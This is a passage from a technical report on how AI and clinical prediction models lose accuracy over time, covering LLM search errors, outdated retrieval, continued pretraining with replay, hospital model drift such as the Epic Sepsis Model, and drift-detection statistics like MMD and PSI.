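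Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, although 38 of its 39 searches led to a correct answer. It often chose "not enough information" when it could have looked the answer up. It was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, which may have discouraged it from searching. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of an error in the test program, so the models' search rates are not strictly comparable. The study is preliminary because each question was run only once and the search records for Gemini and Claude were unreliable.

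Searching every time would prevent missed searches but cause other errors. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but worse at declining to answer questions that have none. Kale found that search also makes a model's stated confidence less reliable. On 783 questions about older facts, search raised accuracy, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 0.08–0.14 to 0.17–0.27.

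### Finding an outdated page

For each model, Kale had two people examine 75 wrong answers that the model had given after searching. A poor query caused 39% to 45% of the errors, and outdated or otherwise inadequate sources caused 40% to 48%. The model had found the right information but failed to use it in 11% to 16% of cases. These ranges leave out GPT-5, whose published percentages add up to 107%.

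Old pages are hard to filter out because they often match a question as well as new ones do. Many retrieval systems collect candidate passages and then use a second program, called a re-ranker, to put the most useful ones at the top. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with 7,316 questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question comes with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, mostly taken from different versions of Wikipedia pages, and every passage has a date.

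Across 19 re-rankers, between 84.5% and 98.3% of the wrong passages ranked above the correct one were outdated. The rest came from the current page but lacked the answer. These percentages depend partly on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, so they don't measure the chance of getting an old page. On questions explicitly about the latest fact, GPT-4o put the correct passage in the top five 98.9% of the time, but its average ranking score was about what it would get by always ranking that passage second.

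Simply favouring newer pages can worsen the ranking for facts that do not change. One method that rewards recent dates raised a ranking score from 62 to 78 out of 100 on changing facts, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on unchanging facts. Better instructions for the re-ranker produced a similar gain on changing facts and lowered the score on unchanging facts by less than two points.

An outdated passage can do harm even when the system also finds the current one. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave models both kinds of passage, along with today's date, each document's date and an instruction to favour the latest information. It scored a correct answer as 1, an admission of uncertainty as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. Adding outdated passages to current ones lowered performance by at least 20%. An outdated passage alone was worse than no relevant passage, because models that would otherwise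 have admitted uncertainty gave confident wrong answers. The models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

If a collection records when each document was valid, software can exclude the wrong versions before they reach the model. Prior and colleagues did this for German statutes. Their program extracted the date from the question, removed every version of the law not in force on that date, and searched the rest. On questions about recent amendments, this method produced the scores above 80% described earlier, while ordinary web search scored 47% with ChatGPT-5.1 and 63% with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

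Web search was especially weak on older law. Average scores were 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for questions set before late October 2014 than for later ones. On one set of questions about superseded law, ChatGPT-5.2 reached a fully correct conclusion 46.9% of the time with web search and 49.6% without it. The date filter works well for statutes because each version has exact start and end dates, and most web pages don't have them.

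### When the page contradicts the model's memory

A model may retrieve the right page and still give the answer it learned in training. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models gave the answer from training 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they gave the page's answer 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The first study only swapped a name in an existing passage, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer. The amount of evidence also matters. In another experiment, models that received 50 to 100 passages gave the answer from training less than 3.6% of the time.

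*Task Matters* (2025) found that models still did worse whenever a task required knowledge and the supplied text contradicted what they had learned, even if the task called for using only the text. Kale's error counts suggest that such contradictions are now a smaller problem than bad queries and bad sources, at least for short factual questions.

Always trusting the page would also be unsafe. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from memory. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also received a plausible but conflicting text. An outdated page could mislead a newly trained model in the same way.

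### Continued pretraining, forgetting and replay

Continued pretraining on newer text puts the new information into the model's parameters, so the model can use it without searching. This training takes far more computation than a search, and the developer usually has to repeat the instruction training afterwards.

Its main risk is forgetting. The same parameters hold both old and new information, and each training step adjusts them to predict the new text better. Unless the developer adds a safeguard, nothing stops that adjustment from making predictions on older text worse. Replay is one such safeguard, and it means mixing old text with the new. In month t, the newest month supplies a share α of the training text, and each of the earlier months supplies

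(1 − α) / (t − 1).

When α is one half, 50% of the text in the 101st month's update comes from that month and 0.5% comes from each earlier month. If every month had an equal share, only about 1% would come from the newest month, so the model would learn little from it.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested these choices on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, released between May 2013 and July 2024. The snapshots provided 2.9 trillion training tokens, and the researchers ran more than 150 experiments on samples of them. Their main models had 3 billion parameters. Each was trained on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot and then on further text split equally among the next 113 updates, for a total of 220 or 440 billion tokens.

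The alternative was to train a new model from scratch roughly every two years. Training seven such models took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, or 2.6 times as much computing as the 440-billion-token run. The table gives average perplexity (lower is better) relative to a model trained from scratch on all the snapshots at once.

| Method | Tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
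| Updates with new text only | 440 billion | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Updates with half new, half old text | 440 billion | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Retraining every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

The run in the second row also made smaller parameter adjustments in later updates, which further reduced forgetting. It performed nearly as well as a retrained model on older text and better on current text, partly because it was updated every month, while a retrained model could be almost two years old. None of the methods stopped the models from ageing, as the last column shows.

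Updating saves training only when compared with the whole decade of repeated retraining. By July 2024, the updated model had trained on 440 billion tokens and the latest retrained model on 220 billion. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion as well, its perplexity was 2.5% above the benchmark on earlier months and 5.7% above it on current ones, both worse than retraining. Updating is therefore a good use of a fixed training budget over many years, but a single model trained from scratch learns more from the same number of tokens.

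### When forgetting helps

Old text is useful in some subjects and misleading in others. Li and colleagues also tested the models on software documentation and on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. These figures are for text from about the same date as each update, measured against the same kind of benchmark as before:

| Test text | New text only | Equal share from every month |
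|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +12.6% |
| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | +4.6% | +9.1% |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +3.9% |
| Mathematics answers | +3.0% | −2.5% |

PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, came out in 2016, so replaying web pages from 2013 leaves less training for pages about it. Many of the useful pages about NumPy, a much older library, are in early snapshots. A model trained only on new text got better at NumPy until 2016 and then gradually forgot it. Mathematical explanations rarely go out of date, so old pages remain useful for mathematics too.

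No single mixture was best for every subject. Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the proportion automatically, or replaying only the most useful old documents. They measured ageing only through perplexity, because tests that mark answers right or wrong were too noisy at this scale.

### An update of six open models

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (September 2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues asked whether existing models could learn from newer web pages without deliberate replay. They updated six models that anyone can download, each with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters: two versions of OLMo 2, three of Llama 3 and one of Gemma 3. The new text came from educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. The standard update used 6 billion tokens and ran on one machine with eight graphics processors.

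The researchers then asked the models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on daily news. Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their original cutoff, and the average F1 gain across all six was 0.043. The largest gain was 0.09, for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Five models also improved on older news, with an average gain of 0.027 across the six. Average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, although OLMo 2 lost up to 0.06 on a test of common sense.

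Older knowledge probably survived because the new data happened to repeat a good deal of the old data. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these collections were new. The rest had been collected before, and many of those pages may not have changed since.

The averages also hide many individual losses. On true-or-false questions about news after the cutoff, the updates changed these shares of answers:

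| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 11.8% |

Across 191 comparisons with different models and settings, each additional correct answer came with about 0.6 additional losses. Some of these changes probably come from guessing, since a true-or-false question has only two answers. Multiple-choice answers changed less often, with the larger OLMo 2 gaining 11.8% and losing 6.0%.

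The gains may also overstate how much news the models learned. Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine training settings for each model and reported the best. Five of the six models also improved on questions from pages published after all of the new training text, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The researchers take this as evidence that the models did not merely memorise articles, but it also means that part of the improvement came from something broader than learning specific events.

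In the study, training on a broader collection of 40 billion tokens worked little better than training on the 6 billion selected for quality, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. The gains survived instruction training in both models tested. Further training on preferred answers helped OLMo 2 but slightly reduced the gains in Llama 3.1.

### Time vectors

An earlier idea was to update a model by arithmetic. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained copies of T5, a Google language model, on text from different years. They then subtracted the original parameters from each copy's:

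time vector for year t = parameters after training on year t − original parameters.

Adding a year's vector to the original model adapts the model to that year. A weighted average of two vectors can also adapt it to the years between them. Nylund and colleagues tested this on identifying a politician's party from a tweet. They averaged the vectors for 2015 and 2020, and the resulting model scored 77.7 out of 100 on the four years between. The 2015 model scored 68.9, the 2020 model scored 69.7, and models trained on the year being tested scored 83.4. The benefit was very small for predicting ordinary news text.

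They also updated a 2015 classifier by adding the difference between two vectors, one trained on unlabelled tweets from a later year and the other on unlabelled tweets from 2015. This improved its score on later tweets without requiring labels for them. However, they tried many weightings and reported the best, and a user without recent labelled examples would not know which to choose.

The method could not produce one model that worked well across all years. Averaging every year's vector gave a small T5 model a score of 60.8 on the tweet task, while training on all the years together gave 78.5. Li et al. and Öncel et al. instead trained models further on much larger collections of text.

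Some later systems still keep updates separate from the original parameters. LexTempus, a legal system that Prior and colleagues describe, adds a small module when legal language changes and selects the modules that suit the period of a question. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, could work as well as updating the whole model. LoRA saved memory but not time, and a developer can remove the added parameters if the update goes wrong.

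### Editing single facts

Model editing changes selected parameters so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, such as the name of a country's prime minister. It doesn't require a large collection of new text, but someone has to identify each fact that has changed.

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) notes that edited facts often fail to carry over to questions that require several steps. An edited model might name the new prime minister correctly but still give the previous one's birthplace when asked where the prime minister was born. Editing therefore suits a few isolated corrections better than something like a revised tax code, where one change affects many answers.

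A model that gives an outdated answer sometimes already has the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined outdated answers from four publicly downloadable models about who held a position. It selected cases where another prompt could draw out the newer answer. Putting a date before the question recovered that answer in 61% to 81% of these cases, without changing the model's parameters. The study found no reliable way to detect such cases in advance, so a user would not know which outdated answers a date could fix.

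### Replacing the model

A replacement model can have both a later training cutoff and better abilities. The developer pays to train it, but anyone who tested the old model for a particular use also has to test the new one. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer may also decide when to withdraw the old version.

A new model with a higher average score is not necessarily better at the task for which someone validated the old one. Many answers can change even when a developer only trains the same model further. After such training, Öncel and colleagues' larger OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 26.0% of true-or-false questions about older news, and from right to wrong on 9.3%. The overall score rose by almost 17 points, but a user whose work depended on the newly wrong answers would have a worse system. A completely new model, with different training data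 and instruction training, could change even more answers.

Switching models can also change when a system searches for information. Mistral Small and GPT-5 mini differed greatly in how often they searched, so questions that triggered a search with the old model may not do so with the new one. Rerunning the original validation questions and comparing the answers one by one would reveal such changes, including new errors that a higher average score would hide.

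## How clinical models lose accuracy within one hospital

Hospitals use prediction models to warn staff about patients who may deteriorate, develop an infection or die. Each model takes a fixed list of inputs from electronic records, such as heart rate, blood results and age. A model can become less accurate even in the hospital that supplied its training data, because the patients, the treatments and the way staff order tests and record results all change.

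### New diseases, treatments and tests

COVID-19 changed hospitals' mix of patients within weeks. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites a hospital that had to shut down its model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, after the model began producing more than twice as many alerts as before the pandemic. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, but staff can respond to only a limited number.

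Better treatment usually reduces accuracy more slowly. EuroSCORE, for example, overestimated deaths after heart surgery by a growing margin. Tests also improve, and *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists more accurate measurement among the causes of declining performance. If a laboratory adopts a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, some patients who would have tested negative before now test positive, and many of them have only mild damage. A positive result then indicates a lower risk than it did in the training data, which is concept shift.

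The pattern of an existing disease can also change. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Luchian, Salim and colleagues, 2025) studies infections with *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium that often resists antibiotics. The researchers used Romanian hospital records to build a model that identifies infections resistant to every drug tested. The model had an AUROC of 0.924 in internal validation on infections from 2020 to 2023, but only 0.586 on those from 2024. Over the same period, the share of fully resistant infections fell from 75% to 38%.

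The fall in prevalence alone cannot explain the lower AUROC. The study is weak evidence that changes in the bacteria made the model less accurate. It had only 270 infections and 65 inputs, so overfitting is likely. The inputs included the results of the drug tests that define full resistance, so a good model should have predicted full resistance accurately in any year. The published counts are also inconsistent, with 93 infections listed for 2024 but only 60 in the 2024 test set.

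### Changes in how staff work and keep records

A clinical model's inputs come only from the patient's record, so they can change even when the patients have not. Kopanitsa uses the term "workflow-induced drift" for changes in the availability, timing or meaning of data caused by new working habits, documentation or computer settings.

Changes in test ordering are a common cause of lost accuracy. Doctors tend to order a lactate test, which can reveal poor blood supply to the organs, when they are worried about a patient. A model trained on such records may learn to associate the presence of a lactate result with higher risk. If the hospital later adds lactate to the routine tests for every admission, healthy patients will have results too, and the model may overestimate their risk. If a shortage or a new policy instead makes doctors order fewer tests, some very sick patients will have no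 result, and the model may underestimate their risk.

New record software can have a much larger effect. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of MIMIC-III, a widely used research database. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the new one gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. After the change, a model that had learned to use item 211 would receive no data from it, although nurses were still recording every patient's heart rate.

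Most researchers could not have seen the effect of this change, because the public version of MIMIC-III protects privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount into the 22nd century. They therefore tested their models on a random mixture of years, which overstated how well a model would do on future patients. Nestor and colleagues obtained permission to see the real year of each stay.

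One study used 21,877 first stays in intensive care. From the first 24 hours of data, its models predicted whether the patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would last more than three days. For each year tested, the researchers retrained the models on data from all earlier years. The largest falls in AUROC were 0.29 for deaths and 0.10 for length of stay, both with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees).

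Retraining every year did not solve the problem, because just after the change few or no past patients had the new codes. Most of the models recovered slowly. One neural network with a built-in method for handling missing values began to improve after about two years of new data.

As a simpler remedy, Nestor and colleagues had experts sort the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical groups, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input. The random forest's AUROC then fell by at most 0.06 for predicting deaths and 0.03 for predicting length of stay. Software that grouped the codes automatically from their written descriptions helped some types of model but not the random forest.

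These were research models, and the 0.29 is close to a worst case. A hospital that replaced its record software would have to reconnect any live model to the new system, and staff would probably notice if every heart rate disappeared. Smaller changes are easier to miss. In 2004, for example, the same hospital suddenly began recording one blood pressure measurement much more often.

Diagnosis codes change too. Beth Israel's records switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases between 2015 and 2016, which increased the number of available codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to predict deaths on each year's data from 2008 to 2019, then tested each model on every year. In both the data and the models' scores, the years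 fell into two groups that roughly matched the two editions, and the switch was associated with worse performance.

The researchers had already merged the codes into broad chapters that both editions share, so translating codes between editions does not always remove the effect of a coding change. But their dates could be wrong by a year in either direction, and any other change at the hospital around 2015 would have produced the same grouping.

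### Four deployed systems followed for up to two years

Tests on old records cannot show how a model behaves once staff rely on it. Kopanitsa followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed their parameters, inputs or alert thresholds.

System A predicted whether a hospital patient would need intensive care within 24 hours and made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. System B predicted sepsis. System C helped specialists make diagnoses in outpatient clinics, using laboratory results and other records. System D used measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days and made 68,000 predictions.

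Kopanitsa compared each system's results before deployment with those from its first six months in use and from the months after that. Systems A and D deteriorated in different ways:

| System and period | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before deployment | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| A, first six months | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.18 |
| A, later months | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.36 |
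| D, before deployment | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| D, first six months | 0.83 | 0.95 | −0.08 |
| D, later months | 0.79 | 0.89 | −0.19 |

In the first six months, System A still ranked patients almost as well as before, so its AUROC gave little reason for concern, but its calibration was already clearly worse. System B followed the same course. Its calibration slope eventually fell from 0.99 to 0.69, and its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75. System C changed least. Its slope ended at 0.85, and its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.82.

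Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently worsened before AUROC did. This fits Systems A and B well, but System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in its first six months, while its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1. A hospital that monitored only calibration might have been slow to notice System D's decline.

The drop between validation and the first six months may come from incomplete data rather than ageing. Developers validate models on complete past records, but a live system can use only the data that has arrived when it runs, so its performance could fall on the first day. The later decline is better evidence of temporal drift, because System A's slope fell by a further 0.17 when it was already in use.

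### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. The measures included missingness (the share of expected inputs that were unavailable when the model ran) and latency (the delay before data reached it). Others tracked changes in which inputs were available, how common the outcome was and patients' demographics.

The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which put measures with different units on a common scale. A more negative coefficient means a stronger association with a low calibration slope.

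| Change | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Later data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Different inputs available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Outcome prevalence | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing inputs were clearly associated with poor calibration in every system. The association with demographics was weak, and none of its four estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. When Kopanitsa repeated the analysis under 12 sets of assumptions, the association was negative in all 12 for missing inputs and latency, but in only six for demographics.

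The data missing from Systems A and B were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed. These inputs are the most likely to show that a patient has just become worse. Without them, a model has to rely on older readings or on default values its designers chose.

This is a plausible explanation for the loss of calibration, but the study cannot prove it. Missingness rose over the same months in which calibration worsened, but the two trends could share another cause or be unrelated. Kopanitsa's combined analysis adjusted for time, and changes in the data tended to come before changes in performance, which makes coincidence less likely. However, the main analysis used monthly figures, and 18 to 24 months provide few observations for separating several overlapping influences.

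The result for demographics may also be weak simply because one organisation's patients don't change much in two years. For instance, the share of System A's patients who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Kopanitsa accepts that population changes may still matter, and they probably matter more during an epidemic or after a hospital merger.

All four systems belonged to a single organisation, so the decline may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The study's only author, Kopanitsa, withheld the names of the systems and their suppliers, and access to the data is restricted, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. The study also excluded systems that their operators retrained or adjusted during the period, so it does not show how well a maintained system would have performed.

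### How a loss of calibration can harm patients

System A's final slope and intercept can be turned into risks for individual patients, using the calibration equation from the first section:

log-odds of the outcome = −0.36 + 0.71 × log-odds of the predicted risk.

For a predicted risk of 80%, the log-odds are log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Multiplying by 0.71 and subtracting 0.36 gives 0.62, which corresponds to a risk of about 65%. The same steps give the other rows:

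| Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 22% | 22% |
| 5% | 8% |

Predictions above about 22% are too high, and those below are too low. Staff may move a patient with a high predicted risk to intensive care who needs the bed less than predicted, and low predictions give them false reassurance. Among 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, the ward would expect 50 to need intensive care, but about 79 would.

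The error matters most near a threshold. If a ward team reviewed every patient with a predicted risk of at least 10%, it would miss patients with predictions between 7% and 10%, even though their actual risk would now be about 10% to 13%.

These figures assume that Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together in one equation. Some researchers do this, including Sapkota, Dear and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*. Others hold the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept separately, which is the convention described in the first section. Kopanitsa does not specify which method the study used.

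If the intercept was estimated separately, the two numbers should not be combined in one equation. An intercept of −0.36 would then mean that System A overestimated risk on average, with the actual odds about 30% lower than predicted. High predictions would be even further from the truth than in the table, and low ones might not be underestimates. In either case, a doctor could no longer rely on the model's percentages as accurate estimates of risk.

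### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known disappointment among hospital prediction models. Epic, an American company that sells electronic record systems, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83.

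University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have to assess eight of them to find one case. These figures imply that the alerts covered only about a third of sepsis cases.

Discussions of ageing models often mention this study, but it does not show that the model aged. The patients were from 2018 and 2019, around the time of the model's release, and the researchers did not compare one year with another. The result is better evidence that the model was poorly designed or transferred poorly to a new hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in later tests elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

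The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, a likely design fault that makes a model vulnerable to changes in how staff work. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent skill came from decisions staff had already made. Such a model gives less useful warning, and its predicted risks can shift whenever a hospital changes its prescribing policy.

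Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, built from many decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. In Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, four US health systems compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits. The researchers set each model's threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases:

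| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, lowest to highest site | 7%–14% | 13%–26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. If each repeated alert is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came in the 12 hours before sepsis. All four health systems had first trained the model on local data, so the study cannot separate the improvement due to local training from that due to the new design.

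The new version also depends on a test result that can arrive late. Epic advises against using its score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can provide one. The researchers had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at Michigan. Even an accurate model would have given no reliable warning for them.

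The four health systems collected their data immediately after introducing version 2, so their results do not show how well it will age. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, provide some early evidence from the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. They trained version 2 on patients from January to May 2023, then ran it from March to August 2024 without showing staff the scores. Weekly AUROCs showed no drift. The training data were 9 to 15 months old during the test, but five and a half months is a short time to look for gradual decline. Because staff did not see the scores, the test also could not reveal changes that alerts might cause.

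Dutta and colleagues also found that the result depended on how they defined sepsis. The same scores for the same patients had an AUROC of 0.85 under one standard definition, 0.89 under another and 0.94 under a third. That spread is more than twice System A's decline in AUROC. If a hospital changes its definition between two checks of a model, the resulting change in AUROC could easily be mistaken for drift or hide real drift.

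Hospitals have been slow to replace version 1. In May 2025, according to Epic's figures, 125 healthcare organisations used it and 78 used version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1. When researchers published a critical review of Epic's prediction tools in 2026, a company spokesperson replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, according to the healthcare journalist Anuja Vaidya. That is a fair point about the current product, but the studies are still relevant to patients in hospitals that have not switched.

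### Models that kept their accuracy

Some unchanged models don't deteriorate noticeably. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. They trained the models on patients from earlier years and tested them on patients from 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at the specialist centre.

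None of the six models had a statistically significant change in AUROC from year to year. At the community hospital, the kidney model's AUROC was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic, unlike at the hospital that had to shut down its sepsis model.

Calibration did change for sepsis and delirium. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers calculated net benefit, which credits correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. The penalty depends on how much unnecessary treatment a doctor would accept to avoid missing a case. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds they considered relevant, so the loss of calibration was probably too small to affect many decisions.

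Part of this stability may come from the choice of inputs. Before training, clinicians removed information that usually appears only after doctors suspect the condition, along with tests that staff order only for high-risk patients. The meaning of these inputs depends heavily on local habits. The first Epic model, by contrast, relied on antibiotic orders.

The kidney models were the only ones whose calibration did not shift, although kidney injury provided some of the early evidence for calibration drift. Kopanitsa cites a 2017 paper by Davis and colleagues that reported drift in both traditional statistical and machine learning models for the condition. The German result shows that drift is not inevitable for a given disease. The kidney models may have stayed stable partly because the researchers identified kidney injury using standard clinical criteria, whereas they relied on discharge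 diagnosis codes for sepsis and delirium. A change in coding habits could alter the recorded number of sepsis cases without any change in the patients.

The German study warrants caution. Most of its authors worked for Dedalus, which sells healthcare software. They also tested the models on stored records, where late-arriving information may appear alongside the rest, so they could have missed the kind of problem that Kopanitsa observed in live systems. They chose their training years partly to avoid years with unreliable diagnosis codes, which a hospital with a live model cannot do.

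The type of model may also affect how well calibration lasts. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression, a simple statistical method, kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients. The slopes of two tree-based models were between 0.88 and 0.93. However, logistic regression does not always stay well calibrated. The same review cites a logistic regression model for deaths among dialysis patients with a slope as high as 1.567.

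## Detecting and correcting drift in a hospital

To find out whether a model has become less accurate, a hospital has to compare the model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. Outcomes took one to three days to become available for Kopanitsa's System A, which predicts transfer to intensive care, and two to eight weeks for System C, which supports diagnosis. A hospital can't fully check a prediction of one-year survival until a year has passed.

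Some monitoring methods recalculate AUROC and calibration once these outcomes are known. Others use only the model's inputs and outputs, which are available as soon as it runs. These can give an earlier warning, but they cannot show directly that accuracy has fallen.

Monitoring a model against outcomes can also mislead if the outcome data are poor. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that checks a fixed sample of 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. Suppose 8% of the men and 20% of the women in the sample receive a false alert, for an overall rate of 9.2%. If women later become 90% of the patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the old sample still gives 9.2%. Hospitals that save money by using software to extract diagnoses from doctors' reports face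 a similar problem, because a change in patients or reporting habits can also make that software less accurate.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The hospital keeps a reference set from a period when the model worked well and compares recent patients' records with it.

Software first reduces each record to a short list of numbers. For an X-ray, these might be 512 numbers from a neural network that summarises images, or just the model's predicted risk for each disease. The software then measures how far apart the two sets are. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

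MMD² = ‖average of φ(x) over old records − average of φ(x) over new records‖²

The function φ turns each list into a longer one that includes nonlinear combinations of the numbers, so the test can detect changes in spread or in how inputs relate to one another even if the averages of the original numbers stay the same.

Some distance between the sets will arise by chance. To allow for this, the software pools the records, shuffles them into two random groups and measures the distance again, usually hundreds of times. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.005.

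In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied such a test to a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients from the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The test compared the model's outputs for different groups of patients, and a rolling 14-day window showed when the outputs had changed.

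The rolling window detected a shift in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave of COVID-19, although a comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years found none. The test also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). The model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. These falls were among the largest across many subgroup comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated them.

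Two of the hospitals also switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, which could have caused concept shift, but the two-sample statistical test detected no change.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is a simpler measure that needs only a spreadsheet. Staff divide an input into bins, such as age groups, and compare the share of patients in each bin with the share in the reference period:

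PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is 0 when the shares are identical. Many users treat a value above 0.1 as a reason to investigate.

Suppose a blood test result was missing for 10% of patients and is now missing for 20%. There are two bins:

- Missing: (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.069
- Present: (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 / 0.90) = 0.012

The index totals about 0.08, which is below the usual alarm level, so a hospital that relied on that level would do nothing even though twice as many patients now lack the result. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a lower index, about 0.07.

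The alarm level is also the same regardless of the number of patients. With ten bins and 100 patients in each period, random variation alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so a small clinic would get frequent false alarms. With 10,000 patients in each period, the average is about 0.002. A large hospital could therefore set a much lower alarm level for important inputs, while a small clinic would need fewer bins or a longer period.

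### Changes in data without harm, and harm without warning

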